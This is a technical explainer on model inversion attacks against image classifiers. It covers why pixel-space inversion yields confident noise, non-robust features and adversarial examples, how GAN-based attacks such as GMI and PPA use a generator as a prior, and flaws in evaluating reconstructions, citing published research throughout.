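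A GAN can also help attack a model that has finished training, but its generator has to be trained on images from another source. *Membership Model Inversion Attacks for Deep Networks* (2019) describes such an attack on a two-layer perceptron trained on six of the ten MNIST digits. The attacker first trained a GAN on a separate collection of characters, then searched its images for ones that the classifier assigned to a chosen class. The search produced recognisable examples of the attacked digits, and the attacker did not need to take part in the classifier's training. However, the GAN's training data included all ten MNIST digits along with ten classes of Arabic numerals, so the generator could already produce every digit the attacker was looking for.

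## Why does optimising pixels produce noise that the classifier accepts as a digit?

Pixel-space inversion can end in noise for two different reasons. First, in a network with hidden layers, gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, an image that no small change improves even though much better images exist. Second, the search can succeed but return an image that isn't a digit. The problem is then ill-posed, because so many images give the high probability for "3" that the attacker requires that this requirement barely constrains how the image looks. Zhang and colleagues name both difficulties as obstacles to inverting deep networks, but don't separate them.

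The classifier's final confidence can distinguish a search stuck in a poor local minimum from one that has solved an ill-posed problem. The first ends with a low probability for "3", and the second with a probability near one and an unreadable image. Hitaj and colleagues show their failed digits without confidence values, so their comparison can't settle which explanation is right, though other experiments on MNIST classifiers come close.

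### Confident labels for noise

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, hoped to generate recognisable pictures by artificial evolution. Their MNIST classifier was a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with an error rate of 0.94%. They started from images in which all 784 pixels were random. At each step the algorithm, which used no gradients, picked one of its images, changed about a tenth of the pixels at random, ran the result through the network, and kept it if it scored higher than the best image so far for any digit.

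In fewer than 50 generations, every run produced images for all ten digits that looked like television static but that the network labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues then switched to drawing images from simple formulas, which favours symmetry and repetition. The new images had more strokes, with vertical bars in many of the "1"s and a low horizontal bar in many of the "2"s. People still couldn't read them, and the network's confidence was again 99.99%.

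Results from evolutionary search may not carry over to gradient descent, which Nguyen and colleagues tried only on a network trained on photographs. Gradient descent also reached 99.99% confidence there, with mostly unrecognisable images. When they added a penalty on large pixel values, as Simonyan and colleagues had done, the images became more recognisable and the confidence fell slightly. Local minima do not easily explain this result. If the search had stopped short of a better and more realistic image, a push towards realism should have raised the confidence.

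A classifier can accept noise as a digit even without optimisation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed 10,000 images of random noise to several MNIST classifiers and counted how often each gave some digit a probability above 0.5.

| Classifier | Noise images labelled as a digit | Average confidence in those labels |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network (has hidden layers) | 98.35% | 92.8% |
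| Softmax regression | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network (responds only near stored reference points) | 0% | none |

About two thirds of the values in this noise lie outside the range that a real pixel can take, and linear models get more confident the further an input is from the data. The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its false digits "5" and none "8", so random noise alone can't be relied on to produce a chosen digit. But on a convolutional network for small colour photographs, a single gradient step from random noise produced the desired class 75.3% of the time, averaged over ten classes.

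These results favour ill-posedness as the explanation. Noise that an MNIST classifier labels confidently is so common that even a successful search can end in it. Later papers on inversion mostly treat this as given. For example, *Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical output of pixel-space inversion on deep networks as adversarial examples, which are inputs that a model labels confidently although people don't see that class in them.

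### What local minima still explain

Local minima also seem to trap the optimisation less than the usual picture of a hilly landscape suggests. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) took pairs of photographs that a network assigned to the same class with near certainty and gradually blended one into the other. The loss usually rose along the way. For pairs of real photographs, the peak averaged 2.27, which corresponds to a probability of about 10% for the class. They then adjusted the worst blend by gradient descent, moving only at right angles to the line between the two photographs. In their example, a change of 1–5% of the maximum pixel value removed the rise in loss.

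Vrabel and colleagues repeated the test with one real photograph and one adversarial example, such as a picture of a revolver altered until the network classified it as a golf ball. The average peak loss rose to 5.82, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.3%. One repair left smaller barriers, but further repairs avoided those too. Confident inputs therefore seem to form one connected region rather than many isolated ones, at least in the photograph classifiers they tested. They conjecture that the same is true of untrained networks, because a space with so many dimensions nearly always contains a path around a barrier.

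That region can also contain images that look like other classes. The method in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) starts from one photograph and moves towards a photograph of a different class, always at right angles to the gradient so that the confidence hardly changes. The resulting images resemble the new class, but the network still gives them the original label with a confidence of almost 1.

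Some searches do fail to find a confident image. Nguyen and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel evolution reached a median confidence of only 21.59% on the photograph network, even after 20,000 generations. Gradient ascent reached 99.99% on the same kind of network, so confident images existed and the evolutionary search failed to find them. Fredrikson and colleagues' long runs on the denoising autoencoder are also an optimisation problem, as is the nearly flat objective that MIFace can have when it starts from a blank image. When an inversion attack returns noise, it therefore helps to check the final probability first. If it is low, a different step size, objective or starting image may help, but if it is already 0.9999, a better optimiser will only find more noise that the classifier accepts.

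Where the search starts also affects which confident image it finds. Replacing each template $w_k$ in the gradient for softmax regression with $\nabla S_k$ gives the version for any network, which rearranges to

$$\nabla \log P_c = \sum_{k \neq c} P_k\,(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_k).$$

The weights $P_k$ add up to $1 - P_c$. Once the network assigns "3" a probability of 99.99%, they add up to 0.0001 and the gradient is almost zero. The search therefore stops near the first image it reaches with such a high probability. A readable 3 further on could raise that probability by at most another 0.0001.

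### The missing prior

What the attacker really wants is an image that is probable given the label, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into two parts:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)} \propto p(y \mid x)\,p(x).$$

The factor $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the label $y$ given the image $x$. The prior $p(x)$ measures how likely such an image is among handwritten digits. The denominator is the same for every candidate image, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. Zhang and colleagues write the ideal attack in essentially this form. Pixel-space inversion without an auxiliary term maximises only $p(y \mid x)$, which amounts to assuming that every combination of pixels is equally likely under the prior.

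Suppose a classifier assigns "3" a probability of 0.9999 for a patch of noise and 0.95 for a slightly untidy handwritten 3. Pixel-space inversion would rank the noise higher. A prior that made the handwritten digit only 6% more likely than the noise would reverse the order, and any sensible prior would make the digit vastly more likely.

The classifier can't supply this prior because its training never required one. The usual loss is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, computed on training images that are all real digits. Nothing in it penalises a confident answer to an unrealistic image, and the softmax always divides a total probability of one among the ten digits, whatever the input. A classifier could therefore label every handwritten digit correctly and still give arbitrary answers to all other images, which make up nearly all of the 10^1888 possible ones. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis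 is that the region a classifier assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy, and that points deep inside it get high confidence even when no real example is nearby.

Teaching the classifier to reject noise did not stop new noise from fooling it. Nguyen and colleagues put 6,000 of their fooling images into an eleventh class and retrained the network. They then evolved new images against it, added 1,000 of those to the class and retrained again, continuing for 15 rounds. By the end the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, but evolution still found unrecognisable images that the newest network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. Each round had covered only the noise found in earlier rounds. A GAN's discriminator gets similar corrections in each batch throughout training, which may be why they are more useful there.

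Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model which also learned $p(x)$ might be harder to fool, because it could discount its own label for an improbable image. Goodfellow and colleagues found discouraging evidence when they tested a generative model of MNIST. It mislabelled 0.88% of ordinary test digits, but 97.5% after they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. However, they didn't check whether the model also rated the altered images as improbable, and an inversion attack needs that rating.

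### Small changes to 784 pixels

A missing prior explains why nothing rules noise out, but not why so little movement is needed to reach a confident label. Part of the answer is that an image has many pixels. Take a logistic regression model that separates 3s from 7s. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixels and equals the logarithm of the odds in favour of "3". Suppose the weights have an average absolute size of 0.05, and change every pixel by 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The score then rises by

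$$784 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 3.92,$$

and since $e^{3.92} \approx 50$, the odds of "3" are about 50 times as high. An image that had a 10% probability of being a 3 now has about 85%. If the directions were random instead, most of the changes would cancel. With every weight of size 0.05, the score would typically move by only 0.14 and the odds by about 15%.

Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in general form. Changing each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$ moves the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average weight. In their test on 3s and 7s, changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate of logistic regression from 1.6% to 99%.

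But the number of pixels can't be the whole explanation. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the ordinary score $w^{T}x$ also grows with the number of pixels, so the disturbance stays the same size relative to the score. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, over 50 times as many, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, they needed a change of total length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or roughly 0.16 per pixel in both cases. If extra pixels made a classifier easier to fool, the change per pixel should have shrunk.

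As the calculation shows, many small changes can add up to a large one. Whether those small changes look like noise depends on the pattern of the weights. If the weights traced the outline of a 3, the 784 changes would draw a faint 3.

### Non-robust features

Some of the patterns that a classifier relies on don't trace anything a person would recognise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

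$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst change $\delta$ from some permitted set, such as small changes to every pixel:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\inf_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on real images, but a small, well-chosen change to the image can make it predict the wrong label.

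To test whether such features carry information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each photograph in CIFAR-10 very slightly until a trained network assigned it to a different class, then gave it that class as its new label. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. A new network trained on it nevertheless classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly when the new labels were chosen at random, and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label. Training on the original set gives 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%. The 43.7% result is more convincing because the visible content of each class was always paired with the same wrong label, so the network can only have learned the right one from the tiny alterations.

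The experiment used photographs, and MNIST images may contain fewer hidden patterns because their backgrounds are plain black. But the same paper's mathematical model shows why a gradient would follow such patterns wherever they exist. In the model, the two classes are Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier has the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which divide the difference between the classes by the variance in each direction.

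Suppose images have just two measurements. The first is the strength of a visible stroke, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with variance 1. The second is a faint pattern spread over many pixels, which averages +0.1 and −0.1, with variance 0.001. The faint pattern is by far the better guide. It identifies the class correctly about 99.9% of the time, against 84% for the stroke. The best weights are

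$$w = \left(\frac{1}{1},\; \frac{0.1}{0.001}\right) = (1, 100).$$

An attacker who follows this gradient changes the faint pattern 100 times as much as the stroke. The average member of the negative class, $(-1, -0.1)$, has a score of −11. Increasing the faint pattern by 0.22 while leaving the visible stroke unchanged gives $(-1, 0.12)$ and a score of +11, so the classifier now assigns the positive class the same confidence it gave the negative one. The gradient is at about 84 degrees to the line joining the two class averages, so it hardly points from one class towards the other.

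The gradient is the direction in which the score rises fastest for a given amount of change, and non-robust features respond most to small changes. Following the gradient therefore fills the image with faint, detailed patterns before any stroke appears. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes these patterns as noise-like and meaningless to people, whereas robust features include visible edges and meaningful combinations of colours.

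Another of Ilyas and colleagues' experiments is close to an inversion attack. They started from one photograph and changed its pixels until a network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to a second, unrelated photograph. With an ordinarily trained network, the result still looked more like the starting photograph than the target. Pixel-space inversion of such a network can therefore match what the network responds to and leave most of the starting image in place. (Networks trained to resist small disturbances behave differently, and this affects how easily an attacker can invert them.)

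Not all of the noise carries information about the class. Tanay and Griffin show that a classifier can depend heavily on directions in which the data hardly vary, because this barely reduces its accuracy. In one example, tilting the boundary by 72 degrees along such a direction changed the label of only 0.2% of the images. The classifier gains no useful feature this way. Tanay and Griffin attribute this dependence to weak regularisation, meaning too little pressure during training to keep the weights small.

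Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, find both kinds of weakness. They attacked one network and checked whether four others, identical except for their random starting weights, also changed their answers. When they allowed only tiny changes, many successful attacks exploited quirks of the one network. With larger changes, most attacks altered features that all the networks shared. Pixel-space inversion doesn't limit how far the pixels change, so its noise probably contains a good deal of shared information, although Crawford and colleagues didn't test inversion. Nguyen and colleagues' results with formula-drawn images are also consistent with a mix of the two. When they showed images evolved on one MNIST network to a second network with different starting weights, it chose the same digit for 46% of them, well above chance.

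Researchers still dispute where the brittle patterns come from. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them are small fragments of meaningful shapes that look senseless on their own. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trace adversarial examples to networks that store more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another and an attacker can trigger many at once. Both ideas may be compatible with non-robust features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), networks trained to resist attack dropped the features with the most interference, and on an artificial dataset these were exactly the non-robust ones.

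### Linear models, depth and convolution

Softmax regression also accepts noise, as Goodfellow and colleagues' 59.8% result shows, and it has no prior either. Simple inversion still works on it because a search from a blank image can only mix the classifier's templates, which are smooth on MNIST. Tanay and Griffin found that the weights of linear classifiers that separate 3s from 7s look much like the average 3 minus the average 7, so following those weights produces a visible shape.

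Goodfellow and colleagues had looked at similar weights and concluded that a person would not readily connect them with 3s and 7s. They differ from Tanay and Griffin partly because they were describing only the signs of the weights. Looking only at signs treats a negligible weight in the corner of the frame the same as a large one in the middle of a stroke. Pixel-space inversion uses the full gradient, so Tanay and Griffin's picture is the relevant one here.

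For a deep network on photographs, Tanay and Griffin describe the disturbance that changes the label as fine-grained and impossible to interpret. That comparison changes the dataset along with the network, so it doesn't show that depth is responsible. There is more direct evidence that gradients in deep networks are poor guides. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, measured how well a face classifier's gradient agreed with the directions in which a realistic face can change. The agreement was only slightly better than for a random direction, even as the classifier's confidence rose steadily. (A generator can discard the part of the gradient that doesn't agree.)

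A deep network's template also changes with the image, often from one small region of the input space to the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a path in the direction of an adversarial attack crosses more of these regions than a path in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption that a deep network is nearly linear around each image, so the 784-pixel calculation is exact only for a linear model. It also suggests that the template keeps changing during an inversion search and that the accumulated steps need not add up to a coherent digit, though nobody has demonstrated the latter on MNIST.

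The role of convolution is even more speculative. One plausible mechanism is max pooling, which Hitaj and colleagues' network uses. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so backpropagation sends the gradient only to the position that produced that value. With two-by-two windows, three out of four positions receive no gradient at that step, which would tend to make the updates speckled.

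The classifier may also accept noise because its local filters respond to the right parts even in the wrong arrangement. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that many of their fooling images for the photograph network repeated one element many times, and that deleting the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence a little. They took this as a sign that such networks learn small and medium-sized features more than an object's overall structure. If a digit classifier does the same, a scatter of correct curves and stroke endings could score as well as a whole 3. The bars in the evolved "1"s and "2"s are slight evidence for this.

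Isolating the effect of convolution would require training a perceptron and a convolutional network to the same accuracy on MNIST, attacking both from the same starting image, and recording the final confidence and whether people can read the result. If both attacks reached 99.99% confidence but only the perceptron's digits were legible, neither local minima nor the missing prior could explain the difference, and convolution would be a much more likely cause.

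## How does a generator make the search easier?

A generator supplies the prior that pixel-space inversion lacks, because every image given to the classifier comes from a network trained to produce realistic images. Zhang and colleagues call their version of this approach the generative model-inversion attack (GMI). Most later attacks on deep image classifiers keep its two stages.

### The two stages of GMI

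In the first stage, the attacker trains a GAN on public images, which don't need labels. GMI uses a Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator returns an unrestricted score instead of a probability:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))].$$

The discriminator's score isn't limited to values between 0 and 1, so it keeps giving the generator a useful gradient even when the discriminator easily tells real images from generated ones. This works only if the score doesn't change too abruptly as the image changes. Fang and colleagues list GMI's GAN as the version that enforces this with a penalty on the discriminator's gradient.

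Zhang and colleagues also train the generator to increase a diversity term, with a weight of 0.5:

$$L_{\text{div}}(G) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1,z_2}\left[\frac{\lVert F(G(z_1)) - F(G(z_2))\rVert}{\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert}\right].$$

Here $F$ is the part of the target classifier that turns an image into internal features, before the classifier computes the class scores. The term is large when different latent vectors give images with clearly different features. It guards against the extreme case where all the generated images have the same features and the classifier's scores can't be used to tell which latent vector is better.

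The diversity term ties the generator to one target classifier, so the attacker needs that classifier's internals before the search begins and has to train a new GAN for each target. Zhang and colleagues left the term out when they wanted to use one GAN against several classifiers.

In the second stage, the attacker freezes all the networks and searches for the latent vector

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \; \bigl[-D(G(z)) - 100 \log P_c(G(z))\bigr].$$

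The $-\log P_c$ term is the identity loss, which falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the chosen class. The $-D$ term is the realism loss. It is needed because the generator produces realistic images only for latent vectors like those used in training, which were sampled from a normal distribution. A search can move $z$ far from those vectors, where training did not constrain the generator's output.

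With a weight of 100, the identity loss is about 230 when the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.1, about 1 at 0.99, and 0.01 at 0.9999. Unless the discriminator's scores are very large, the search therefore depends mostly on the classifier, and realism matters mainly once the target's probability is close to 1.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starting vectors and kept the result with the lowest identity loss. Because they didn't use the realism loss in that final choice, this method can select an image with slightly higher classifier confidence over a more realistic one.

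Many later attacks drop the realism loss. Fang and colleagues explain that the discriminator learned realism from public images, so it can pull the result towards the public data and away from the private data. For example, a discriminator trained only on the digits 0 to 4 may give a well-formed 7 a poor score.

### From latent steps to pixel steps

Peng and colleagues worked out what the generator does to the classifier's gradient. Suppose the latent vector has $k$ entries and the image has $d$ pixels. The generator's Jacobian $J$ is a table with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and each column lists how much every pixel changes when one latent entry increases slightly. If $L$ is the identity loss, the chain rule gives

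$$\nabla_z L = J^{T}\, \nabla_x L.$$

Each entry of the latent gradient therefore compares the pixel gradient with one change that the generator is able to make. If the attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ against the latent gradient, the image changes by

$$G(z - \eta \nabla_z L) - G(z) \approx -\eta\, J J^{T}\, \nabla_x L.$$

The right-hand side is a combination of the columns of $J$. These columns span the tangent space, the set of directions in which the image can change slightly and still be one the generator can produce. For a digit, such a change might thicken the stroke or slant it. Any part of the pixel gradient at right angles to all the columns becomes zero when multiplied by $J^{T}$, so it has no effect on the search.

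An example with two pixels shows how much this can change the result. Suppose that both pixels are equally bright in every real image, so the image manifold is the line $x_1 = x_2$, and that the true digit is at $(1,1)$. The classifier's score for the class is

$$S = 0.2\,(x_1 + x_2) + 3\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

The second part is zero on every real image. It doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy, so training does little to remove it, but it dominates the gradient, which is $(3.2, -2.8)$ everywhere. The attacker starts from a blank image and uses a step size of 0.1.

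| Search | Steps | Image reached | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1 | (0.32, −0.28) | 1.81 |
| Latent vector, with $G(z) = (z, z)$ | 25 | (1, 1) | 0.40 |

After a single step, the pixel search produces an image that scores more than four times as high as the true digit but looks nothing like it. In the latent search, multiplying by $J^{T}$ adds the two entries of the gradient to give $3.2 - 2.8 = 0.4$, so each step raises $z$ by 0.04 and the search reaches the digit after 25 steps. By score alone, the generator makes the search slower and the result worse. It helps only because the attacker wants a digit, and the score is a poor measure of whether an image is one.

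The latent search also needs something to stop it. A 26th step would give $(1.04, 1.04)$, which is still on the line but brighter than any real digit. A brightness limit or a realism loss could prevent this.

The latent step multiplies the pixel step $(0.32, -0.28)$ by $JJ^{T}$, which moves the image by $(0.04, 0.04)$. This is twice the pixel step's orthogonal projection onto the line, $(0.02, 0.02)$, so $JJ^{T}$ is not an orthogonal projector. The generator $G(z) = (10z, 10z)$ produces exactly the same images, but with it the first step would be 100 times as long and would land at $(4, 4)$.

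When there are several latent entries, this stretching can change the direction as well as the length. Suppose one entry changes the thickness of a stroke, another changes its slant, and the first alters the pixels ten times as strongly. If the pixel gradient points equally towards both changes, the image will move 100 times as far towards a different thickness as towards a different slant. The search path therefore depends partly on how the generator arranges its latent space, which has nothing to do with the private data.

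### How much of the gradient lies in the tangent space?

To measure the useful part of a gradient, Peng and colleagues replaced $JJ^{T}$ with a true orthogonal projector $P$ onto the tangent space and computed an alignment score:

$$\frac{\lVert P\,\nabla_x L\rVert}{\lVert \nabla_x L\rVert}.$$

The score is 1 if the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if it is at right angles to it. A random direction has an expected score of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, because on average its squared length is spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions and a share of $k/d$ falls in the tangent space. For MNIST with 100 latent entries, this is $\sqrt{100/784} \approx 0.36$, so a gradient that scores 0.36 is no better aligned than random noise.

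Peng and colleagues measured about 0.15 and 0.18 for two ordinary face classifiers. The inputs had 12,288 numbers (64 by 64 pixels in three colours), and the tangent space, taken from Stable Diffusion's image decoder, had 256 dimensions, so the chance level is about 0.14. Even for the classifier with the value of 0.18, only about 3% of the gradient's squared length was in the tangent space.

They took those measurements on training photographs. They measured the similarly low scores during actual attacks using the attackers' own generators, for which the score expected by chance is about 0.09 with a small GAN and 0.06 with a large one.

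The gradients of digit classifiers seem to be better aligned with the data manifold. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) trained an image generator on MNIST and used it to draw new 32-by-32-pixel digits that lie exactly on a ten-dimensional manifold. They then trained a convolutional network to classify these digits, and it was more than 99% accurate. Its gradients had an average alignment of 0.31 with the manifold's tangent space, about three times the chance level of 0.10, but about nine tenths of their squared length was still outside that space.

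For a 3, the part of the gradient in the tangent space was negative where extra strokes would turn the digit into an 8, while the part outside the tangent space consisted of scattered spots. When Bordt and colleagues asked people which part looked more structured, they chose the tangent part in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the other.

This is good evidence that a convolutional network can contain legible information about digits even when its raw gradient looks like noise. But the digits came from a generator with only ten latent dimensions, so they were probably tidier than real handwriting. Bordt and colleagues also did not run an inversion attack.

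They also tracked the alignment during training. It started at chance level, rose quickly, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. This is consistent with the suggestion by Sariyildiz and colleagues that gradients are better behaved early in training.

### Does better alignment help the attacker?

Peng and colleagues proposed that classifiers are easier to invert when their gradients are better aligned with the generator's tangent space. They tested this first by changing the classifier and then by changing the attack.

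One problem with the hypothesis is that low alignment can't hurt a latent search by itself. The latent gradient $J^{T}\nabla_x L$ depends only on the part of the pixel gradient in the tangent space, so noise outside that space has no effect on it. In the two-pixel example, replacing the 3 in the score with 300 lowers the alignment from 0.07 to less than 0.001, but the latent search still takes the same 25 steps to the same digit. Low alignment can matter only as a sign that the part inside the tangent space is also weak or misleading.

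Peng and colleagues changed a face classifier by training it further with an extra reward for alignment. They then used an improved form of GMI to attack versions saved at different points in that training.

| Classifier | Alignment | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| Slightly more aligned | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| More aligned | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
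| Most aligned | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Attack accuracy rose by almost three percentage points while test accuracy fell by about the same amount, even though Zhang and colleagues had argued that classifiers with less predictive power should be harder to invert. When Peng and colleagues increased the alignment further, attack accuracy dropped to 69.7%, which they attribute to the loss of test accuracy. Attack accuracy also rose and then fell on another face classifier.

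The rise is small, however, and Peng and colleagues ran only one attack on each classifier. The baseline classifier also didn't receive the additional training, so some of the difference could come from the longer training. The results fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for it.

Changing the attack while leaving the classifier the same had a larger effect. At each step of the search, Peng and colleagues made 50 altered copies of the current image, averaged the classifier's gradients over the copies, and sent the average back through the generator. They applied this to Plug & Play Attacks (PPA), which uses a ready-made face generator. Against a ResNet-18 network trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, attack accuracy rose from 86.1% to 88.4% when the copies differed by random noise, and to 91.3% when they differed by small crops, flips and rotations. On FaceScrub, another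 face collection, crops and rotations raised accuracy from 81.5% to 93.8%.

The averaging also raised the alignment scores. Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing noise outside the tangent space, but the generator was already discarding that noise. If averaging helped, it must have improved the part of the gradient inside the tangent space, perhaps by cancelling influences that depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. It also changes the attacker's goal, since the image must now keep its label when cropped or tilted slightly, as a real photograph would.

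Averaging over noisy copies doesn't always help. In one attack on low-resolution faces, it lowered the accuracy from 32.1% to 29.9%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the reconstructions in such cases were already so poor that extra noise made the gradients less informative. Averaging also slows the attacks, adding about 60% to the running time on ResNet-18 and making some low-resolution attacks more than ten times slower.

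### Dimensions, gradients and realistic images

A generator could help for at least three reasons. It reduces the number of dimensions to search, it filters the gradient, and it confines the search to fairly realistic images. GMI combines all three, so its success doesn't show which of them matter.

Reducing the number of dimensions is probably not enough. In the two-pixel example, an attacker could use the bad generator $G(z) = (z, -z)$, which also has a single latent entry. One step would produce $(0.6, -0.6)$, which has a score of 3.6 but is even further from a digit than the result of the pixel search.

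Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, tested the effect of fewer dimensions separately, though not for inversion. They looked for the smallest change within a randomly chosen set of $m$ dimensions that would make a classifier mislabel a real image. Their theory predicts that this change is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the smallest unrestricted one, where $d$ is the total number of dimensions. For a LeNet trained on MNIST, the average length was within 5% of the prediction, even with one hundredth of the dimensions.

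With 100 random dimensions out of 784, the formula gives a factor of 2.8. This factor would make little difference to an inversion attacker, who can change the image as much as they like. The attacker could still exploit the classifier's weaknesses within 100 random dimensions, so the generator's benefit must come from which dimensions it uses.

Having fewer dimensions to search helps an attacker who has only black-box access. Estimating a gradient takes 200 queries for a latent vector with 100 entries, compared with 1,568 for the pixels of an MNIST image.

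A generator doesn't guarantee an easier search, though. Even for softmax regression, the search can get stuck at a local maximum because the generator maps latent vectors to images nonlinearly. GMI's five random starts are one precaution against this. In their PPA experiments, Peng and colleagues sampled 2,000 latent vectors for each class and started the search from only the 100 most promising.

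The effects of filtering the gradient and confining the search are harder to separate. The two are equivalent when the manifold is a straight line, as in the two-pixel example, but the manifold of real digits is curved. An attacker could project each pixel gradient onto the tangent space and then change the pixels directly. Each step would start along the manifold, but the image would gradually drift off it. Comparing that search with an ordinary latent search would show how much confinement adds, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues report this comparison. The averaging experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the gradient, because they improve the gradient without changing the generator.

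The evidence that confinement helps is indirect but fairly strong. Zhang and colleagues ran pixel-space inversion on face classifiers and got meaningless images. The target classifier gave these images the intended labels, but a separate evaluation classifier recognised almost none of them, so the target's confidence alone was not enough. Realism alone was not enough either, since faces generated without using the target classifier had an attack accuracy of zero, whereas GMI reached up to 46%.

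*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) tests this more directly on Squiggles, an artificial dataset whose images come from a known formula. The formula also determines the true label, so the experimenters could check whether a move through the latent space had fooled the classifier or had really turned the image into another class. These latent-space attacks had only limited success. Larger moves changed the true label more often and tended to make the images easier to classify. If digits behave similarly, a latent search that makes a classifier more confident in "3" will usually produce something more like a 3.

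Restricting the search to images the generator can produce helps only if those images resemble the private ones. Zhang and colleagues found that attack accuracy changed by no more than about 7 percentage points when they cut the number of people in the public data from 1,000 to 100. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points when they switched to a different collection of faces, in which more people wore sunglasses. They recovered much of the loss by cropping the new photographs and rotating them so that the eyes were level.

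### Realistic images can still be wrong

Realistic images can fool a classifier, despite the limited success on Squiggles. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) describes a search through the latent space of a GAN for MNIST digits that a classifier mislabels. The search also required a second classifier to label the digits correctly, but *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that this doesn't guarantee a realistic image. Human judges therefore had to check the results, and they confirmed that some of the digits had fooled the first classifier.

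Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, searched for pairs of latent vectors that give similar images but different classifier outputs. They used such pairs to attack Defense-GAN, which tries to protect a classifier by replacing each input with the closest image a generator can produce. The attack reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 3%. Restricting the inputs to a generator's images therefore doesn't remove all of a classifier's weaknesses.

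The same problem affects face reconstruction. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 27 combinations of attacks, classifiers and datasets. The researchers gave Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model, each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether they all showed the same person. For PPA against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, the usual evaluation classifier accepted 91.4% of the reconstructions, while Gemini accepted 28.4%. For another attack, whose generator had learned from faces in works of art, the evaluation classifier accepted 72.5% and Gemini 1.6%.

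Ho and colleagues argue that many of these faces are adversarial examples, since they show a different person but still get the target's label. When they tested PPA reconstructions that didn't show the right person, the evaluation classifier still labelled 89% of them as the target, compared with fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs of unrelated people. The evaluation classifier probably shared many of the target classifier's weaknesses, because both were trained for the same task on the same private photographs.

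Gemini also makes mistakes. When Ho and colleagues tested it on real photographs, it recognised about 94% of matching pairs and wrongly accepted about 4% of non-matching pairs, though it may be stricter with generated faces. But errors of that size are too small to explain a gap of more than 60 percentage points.

This also casts some doubt on the gains from averaging, because Peng and colleagues measured them with the same kind of evaluation classifier. Averaging over crops and rotations might partly favour patterns that mislead both classifiers. But the reconstructions also moved slightly closer to the private photographs when measured with a separate face-recognition network, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

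A generator can make even a useless gradient look meaningful, so with digits it is hard to tell how much the classifier contributed. Bordt and colleagues found that random directions in the tangent space look structured. An attacker who replaced the classifier's gradient with random numbers would still see one plausible digit change smoothly into another. As a control, the attacker can repeat the attack on a classifier with random weights and count how often the attack produces the requested digit.

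## How much does a generator improve the results on digits?

Zhang and colleagues got an attack accuracy of 40% on MNIST with simple inversion and 80% with GMI. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a separately trained evaluation classifier assigns to the requested class. Other groups have since run GMI on MNIST and got 8% and 92%. The groups used much the same search, but they trained their generators on different images and attacked classifiers that covered different digits.

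### The original comparison

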